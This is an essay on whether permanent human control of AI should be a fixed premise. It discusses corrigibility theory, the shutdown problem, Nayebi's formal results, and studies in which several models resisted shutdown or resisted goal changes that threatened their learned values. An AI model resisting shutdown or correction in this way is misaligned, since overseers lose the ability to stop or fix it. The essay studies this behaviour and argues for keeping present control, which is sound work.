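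## Permanent human control as a fixed premise

Permanent human control is the premise that humans should always keep the final power to correct or stop AI systems. It allows agents to work alone for weeks, as long as somebody can still stop them. Many arguments for it support human control only for now, while nobody can reliably check what an AI system is trying to do. A research lead should therefore ask how long each argument will remain sound.

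### Now, until trust is established, or forever

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed AI that far surpasses people in particular fields, such as medicine, but stays subordinate to them and keeps "humanity in the driving seat, always". He argued that people would have to contain and align a superintelligence "constantly, in perpetuity" because it could keep improving itself. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reported that Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026 that bars its own models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

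According to Anthropic's summary of its 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Claude should not undermine human oversight "during this critical period of AI development". *Being Broadly Safe*, the chapter on oversight, puts this requirement above ethics when the two conflict, but denies that "being overseeable takes precedence over being good", on the grounds that a good person in Claude's position would accept human checks for now.

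Many people who work on corrigibility hold the intermediate view that humans should keep control until they can verify that an AI system deserves trust. One of them, MIRI researcher Max Harms, hoped in *0. CAST* (2024) that a corrigible superintelligence in responsible hands could "end the acute risk period". In a debate published in November 2025, he described corrigibility as a stepping stone to AI that is itself good, which he thinks is the only aim that makes sense in the very long run.

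Anthropic's claim for human control applies only until the critical period ends, and the company has not said when that will be. Harms's claim applies until people can give an AI system good values and know that they have succeeded, which would require a test that nobody has. Of the three, only Suleyman's claim is permanent, so an objection to permanent control might not weaken the case for control this year.

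### Why an ordinary goal gives a reason to resist shutdown

All three views require systems that accept correction. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, introduced that term to AI safety and set out broad conditions for it, which Thorstad lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

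Soares and colleagues also gave five narrower conditions for shutdown, which Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates:

1. The system shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't try to get itself shut down.
4. Any systems it builds also respect shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal as usual.

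These conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose a system's goal is to deliver parcels. Let V be how well it expects to achieve that goal if it keeps running, and W the value it places on being shut down. If it leaves the button alone, someone will press it with probability g. By interfering, it can lower that probability to f. Interfering therefore gains it

(g − f) × (V − W).

A system that delivers parcels can't deliver them while switched off, so it normally values staying on (V) more than being shut down (W). This gives it a reason to resist shutdown even if it has no fear of death. If the developers raise W above V to compensate, the system has a reason to press the shutdown button itself.

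Soares and colleagues examined setting W exactly equal to V, which makes the system indifferent to shutdown. But an indifferent system has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button or to give one to the systems it builds, so the fourth condition fails.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of this result. Thorstad explains that it depends on six assumptions, including that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button. Developers might avoid the theorem's conclusion by making the agent dislike the tampering. Thorstad also describes a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked, which suggests that a request can change what an agent prefers. The example helps with the first condition more than the second, since the dog may still prefer that nobody asks.

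Thorstad gives a different reason to doubt that any of this leads to catastrophe. An AI system may have several goals, and if one of them is human welfare, avoiding shutdown could conflict with it. A catastrophe would also frustrate many goals a system might have. The formula above shows that a system with one simple goal has a reason to resist shutdown, but in a system with many goals, the strength of that reason depends on what the goals are and how the system weighs them.

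### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms proposes to remove the conflict by giving the system only one goal, which is to keep a designated person or group, its principal, able to understand, correct and control it. He calls this Corrigibility as Singular Target, or CAST. The system would work on curing a disease because the principal asked it to, and would have no reason to continue if the principal said stop.

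Harms gives two main reasons for preferring this to training AI systems to be good. He thinks corrigibility is a much simpler idea than human values, so developers are more likely to get it right. He also hopes that a nearly corrigible system would help its developers correct its remaining faults, whereas a system with slightly wrong values would defend those values. But he recognised from the start that systems might instead become less corrigible as they learned, and he didn't know which tendency would be stronger.

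In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) wrote examples to teach corrigibility to a language model. In one, the principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, but the agent gives the usable tins to a food bank. They mark this as a failure because the agent is pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it. They also mark it as a failure when the agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. Potham and Harms replaced the word "corrigibility" with an invented one, "anapartistic", because models tend to associate "corrigibility" with ethical reasoning.

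Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, debated Harms in November 2025. Both thought that companies rushing to build superintelligence would probably cause a disaster, and both preferred corrigibility to good values as a target because it leaves more room for mistakes. Gillen doubted that developers could make a system corrigible by finding and fixing its flaws in corrigibility one at a time. He also had trouble seeing the simple core that Harms sees in corrigibility.

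Gillen's doubt about method is serious, because fixing the failures that developers have found gives them little assurance about the ones they haven't. The dispute over whether corrigibility is simple is easier to test. Harms suggested asking many people what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in various situations. If corrigibility is one simple idea, their answers should mostly agree. This is a good test in Lakatos's sense, since wide disagreement would count against Harms's claim, and it would take very little time or money.

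Harms has since added notes beside the original claims in *0. CAST*, saying that his mathematical measure of corrigibility "failed catastrophically" and that he is less hopeful about correcting a nearly corrigible system step by step. The measure was in the protective belt, so he could discard it and keep the agenda. The hope that such a system can be corrected is closer to the core, because it is one of the main reasons to aim for corrigibility.

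### How much testing has followed

Wilbin interviewed Harms in October 2025 and reported Harms's view that essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers had tested his proposal. That June, Potham and Harms had published a plan to train models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to be purely corrigible, give them instructions such as "be helpful, harmless, and honest", and see whether they would drop those instructions when the principal said so. Nothing outside the researchers' control prevents anyone from starting with the smallest models, so the agenda is neglected rather than stagnant in Branahl's sense.

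*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), which appeared after Harms made his proposal, describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. The agent scores each action by the reward it would expect if it could block all updates to its goals without effort, and it looks no further ahead than the current step. It therefore gains nothing by putting effort into blocking them. Hudson found that such goals produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models prompted with them. If the method also works in training, developers may not need to make corrigibility the only goal.

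Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether ordinary models accept shutdown. They gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

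An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind then found that telling models they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem eliminated resistance in the three models it tested. Much of the original result may therefore have come from confusing instructions. Thorstad adds that no model in the study would have caused serious harm by continuing, and that one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions.

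*STR* (2026) bears more directly on Harms's worry that values interfere with corrigibility. It reports results for Google's small Gemma-3-4B model on 716 test questions about accepting changes to its goals. The model scored about 92% when a change would leave it equally helpful, harmless and honest, and 54% when the change would make it less so. If a higher score means more willingness to accept the change, which seems likely, the model resisted mainly when correction threatened the values it had learned. Many people will think it was right to resist, but a model with subtly wrong values could resist correction for the same reason.

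Models may also recognise these tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into records of ordinary tasks, including real sessions with software developers, so researchers can keep making new tests as the old ones leak into training data. None of these studies trained a model to have corrigibility as its only goal, so Harms's main prediction remains untested.

### What Nayebi proved

Nayebi's results are the most ambitious formal work on the subject. He proves that no single reward can satisfy all five shutdown conditions in every setting where the system can switch itself off, tamper with its own reward, or cause disasters that it is mistakenly rewarded for. He therefore gives the system five separate scores, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and being useful. The scores are weighted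 so that the system can't gain by trading safety for usefulness.

Suppose the weights are 10 for waiting for approval, 8 for the off switch, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 1 for usefulness. Scores for waiting, truthfulness and usefulness run from −1 to 1, and the other two run from −1 to 0. A system that acts without approval loses 2 × 10 = 20 points. It can't gain any points for the off switch, because waiting already earns full marks there. The most it could gain is 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for usefulness, or 19 in all, so waiting always scores higher.

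The guarantee reduces performance, because the best system of this kind asks permission before every action. Thorstad calls such a loss a safety tax. The loss would be very large for a company whose agents sell because they can work unsupervised.

Nayebi also considers long sequences of actions by systems whose scores are slightly wrong. Let γ be the weight the agent gives the next step compared with the present one, ε the size of the errors, and C a constant that depends on the safety margins. The chance of any violation in T steps is at most

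ε × C × (γ^−T − 1) / (γ^−1 − 1).

The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total score possible in one step. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, while M is more than four times that weight, so the theorem applies only if γ is below 1/9. The agent must therefore give very little weight to the future. With γ at 0.1, the last factor in the formula is 111 for three steps and about 1.1 billion for ten. Unless the errors are almost zero, the limit soon exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The proof thus gives little support to a claim about the long run, though this doesn't show that such a system would misbehave.

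Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these conditions. Such a program could solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that. But people can prove that many particular programs stop, and they might prove that a particular AI system stays corrigible. Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible for any agent, so permanent control may have to consist of repeated checks.

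### The argument for permanence

Suleyman doesn't set out his case in steps, but it seems to need premises like these:

1. If people lose the power to correct a superintelligent system, they may suffer a catastrophe that they can't undo.
2. They will never have good enough evidence to give up that power safely.
3. They can keep it for all time.
4. Whoever holds it will use it well enough.
5. Keeping AI systems subordinate forever does them no serious wrong and sacrifices nothing of comparable value.
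6. Therefore, people should keep the power for all time.

The first premise is plausible even if Thorstad is right that the evidence for it is thin, because it is only the claim that a catastrophe may happen. It supports temporary control as well as permanent control, so the case for permanence depends on the other premises.

#### A test for ending control

People who want human control to be temporary have to say how they would know when to end it. Suppose that a new system is equally likely to be trustworthy or not, and that a test passes every trustworthy system and 10% of the others. The odds are then 10 to 1 that a system that passes is trustworthy. If misplaced trust would do 999 times as much harm as justified trust would do good, the odds need to be at least 999 to 1, so the test can pass no more than about one in a thousand untrustworthy systems. A deceptive system would also be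 trying to pass, and repeating the test after handing over control would not help, because people would no longer have the power to act on the result.

The decision also needs a legitimate procedure. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that Anthropic expects to revise the document but doesn't say who must approve the changes. A company that promises control "during this critical period" could therefore end that period just by revising the document.

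This is a strong reply to anyone who would hand over power soon. But the second premise, that people will *never* have good enough evidence, is a prediction about all future science, and nobody has a record of success with such predictions. Researchers may learn to read a network's goals from its internals or to prove that it will keep them. The difficulty of testing supports human control only until someone develops a good enough test, which is the intermediate claim.

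#### Whether control can last

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that people cannot control superintelligent AI. One of his arguments is a paradox in which someone orders a fully obedient system to disobey, and it fails whatever it does. This shows only that no system can follow every conceivable order, and people don't need a system that can.

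His example of a self-driving car is more troubling. A passenger says, "Stop the car." A system that obeys literally brakes in the middle of the motorway. A more sensible one pulls over where it is safe, and one that guesses the passenger's purpose looks for a toilet. The system that interprets most freely decides for itself what is good for the passenger and drives to the gym. More interpretation reduces the harm from taking orders literally, but it also leaves the passenger less in charge. As tasks become harder to understand, people will have to rely more on the system's interpretation.

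Requiring human control to be permanent makes the problem much harder. If the chance of losing control is 1% a year, people are more likely than not to have lost it after 69 years. At 0.1% a year, it takes 693 years. Any constant risk, however small, makes losing control almost certain eventually. Control can last only if the risk keeps falling quickly enough. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the chance that people never lose control is about 90%. The same arithmetic applies to handing power to a benevolent AI system and hoping that it stays benevolent.

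Suleyman wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how to contain a superintelligence. He therefore treats permanent control as a requirement rather than a forecast. His partial answer is to build systems for particular fields, which should be easier to contain. He admits that less safe systems might develop faster, so this approach would need almost everyone to cooperate. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports Suleyman's view that to coordinate, laboratories would have to tell third parties how capable their models are.

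If Yampolskiy is right that superintelligence can't be controlled, people could still meet the requirement of permanent human control by never building it. But nobody could then use that requirement to justify an agenda that aims to build superintelligence and control it forever.

#### Whose control

In practice, human control of an AI means control by a company, a government or one person. Nayebi proved that corrigibility and benefit are independent, because a perfectly corrigible system can do harm if its overseer fails to stop it when they should. Harms himself warns that corrigible AI is extremely vulnerable to misuse and that only "wise representatives" should ever control a superintelligent one. An agent that writes a Holocaust-denial pamphlet on request is an example of such misuse. A reviewer of Harms's proposal also worried that it would concentrate power excessively.

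Permanent human control also makes bad rule more dangerous. Dictators have always been mortal and have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A regime with perfectly obedient AI systems might not need those people, and it could pass the systems on to its successors.

Potham and Harms propose certifying principals, auditing them and making them legally liable for what their systems do. They also want technical limits on certain harmful actions, whatever the principal commands. Those limits would have to be in separate software that the principal can't remove, because if they were inside the model, corrigibility would no longer be its only goal. These measures are sensible, but they assume a legitimate government.

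A better reply separates the power to stop a system from the power to command it. *Being Broadly Safe* says that oversight doesn't mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic, but it asks Claude not to undermine people with proper authority when they tell it to stop something. A tyrant who can only stop AI systems can do much less harm than one who can make them do anything, although switching off a hospital's systems would still kill people. So the objection that the controllers might be bad is much stronger against permanent obedience than against a permanent power to stop.

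#### The interests of AI systems

Suleyman writes in his essay that "humans matter more than AI". In September 2026 he also said that AIs are not conscious and that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). Anthropic is less sure about consciousness. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's constitution treats consciousness and moral rights as questions that sophisticated AI systems make necessary.

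Even if Suleyman is right about present systems, treating permanent human control as a fixed premise requires a claim about every system anyone will ever build. If some future systems can suffer or have plans of their own that matter, permanently subordinating them might be a wrong on an enormous scale, because there could be far more of them than people.

One reply is that a system which doesn't mind being shut down loses nothing when it happens. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reject this kind of reasoning in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). A slave who has been raised to be content is still a slave, and they argue that people who create an AI system with the moral standing of a person shouldn't design it to value itself less than it deserves.

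This objection is a strong argument against making human control permanent, but a weak one against having it now. Societies restrict the freedom of people whose interests plainly count, such as patients with a dangerous infection, when the risk to others is high enough. But they owe those people some care and a way to have the restriction reviewed. A developer that isn't sure whether its models have interests could keep their weights instead of deleting them, so that shutdown isn't final.

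#### Machines that might judge better

If someone eventually built an AI system with much better moral judgement than people have, a permanent human veto would sometimes stop it from doing the right thing. People have often been wrong about morality for centuries. If the slave-owners of 1750 had gained a permanent power to overrule everyone else, abolition might never have happened.

Some people who build AI already expect humans to give up the power to overrule it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) found that many people in San Francisco consider yielding control to a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. An employee of a leading laboratory told her that it wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed.

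That is a forecast, and it gives nobody a reason to stop resisting. The argument from better judgement is more serious, but people could keep the final say and still take advice from a wiser machine. Their veto would then do harm only when they wrongly overruled it. They would also keep some say in their own future, which Teslo thinks even the optimistic visions leave little room for. Until people have a good test, they can't easily tell a machine that judges better from one that argues better. If such a test is ever developed, the veto may do more harm than good, and people who had made permanent control beyond question would have no way to respond.

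### What to protect, and for how long

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution, distinguishes near-term safety from permanent safety. Near-term safety means that people get through the arrival of superintelligent AI without losing control to it, and permanent safety means that they also stay safe from every later system. The distinction matters here because people can work on permanent safety after achieving near-term safety, with better tools and more evidence, but may never get the chance if they lose control first.

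Present human control of AI deserves the most protection. A research lead should treat it as a fixed requirement for any system that could do irreversible harm, with no exceptions for particular products, because misplaced trust could be impossible to correct. Keeping control also leaves other options open, including giving up control later.

Decisions about how to end control should follow the intermediate claim. Developers should say in advance what evidence would justify giving a system more freedom and who would judge it, and the judges shouldn't be people who profit from the answer. Developers can extend trust in small, reversible steps, for example by letting a system manage one power station before a whole grid. A review every two years would be reasonable, provided that control continues by default if the reviewers disagree.

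Research agendas shouldn't treat the permanence of human control as a fixed premise. The case for permanence depends on predictions about science, politics and the minds of future machines that nobody can make with any confidence. People in 2200 will know more about all three, so the best people can do for them now is to leave them able to decide whether human control should continue.

The assumption that developers can make a system lastingly corrigible has too poor a record to rely on when releasing a model, but researchers can reasonably endorse it while they test it. A funder could pay for three small models that differ only in their training: one with corrigibility as its only goal, one that combines corrigibility with ordinary values, and one trained with Hudson's method. Researchers could then compare them on new shutdown tests of the kind that *ShutdownMod* makes. Harms's view implies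 that the first model should accept corrections that the second resists. If those two behave alike at several sizes, or Hudson's model does as well as the first and is more useful, the funder should stop paying for work on corrigibility as an only goal.

The commitment to human control would be degenerating if its supporters kept using the word "control" while people's actual power shrank. At first, "control" might mean that engineers understand what a system is doing and can stop it within a minute. A few years later, it might mean that a reviewer approves 1,000 of the system's decisions in an eight-hour day, at about 29 seconds each. Later still, the off switch works, but no official would dare to use it because hospitals and banks depend on the system. The company truthfully reports every year that a human has the final say, although by the end this is only a formal veto.

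Regular drills would show whether people are losing control of a system. Twice a year, an outside team could insert harmful decisions among the system's real ones and count how many the overseers catch. The team could also switch the system off for an hour and record how long the shutdown took and which services failed. If the overseers catch fewer each year, or the company cancels the drill because an hour without the system would be too dangerous, people have already lost much of the control that the premise was supposed to protect.
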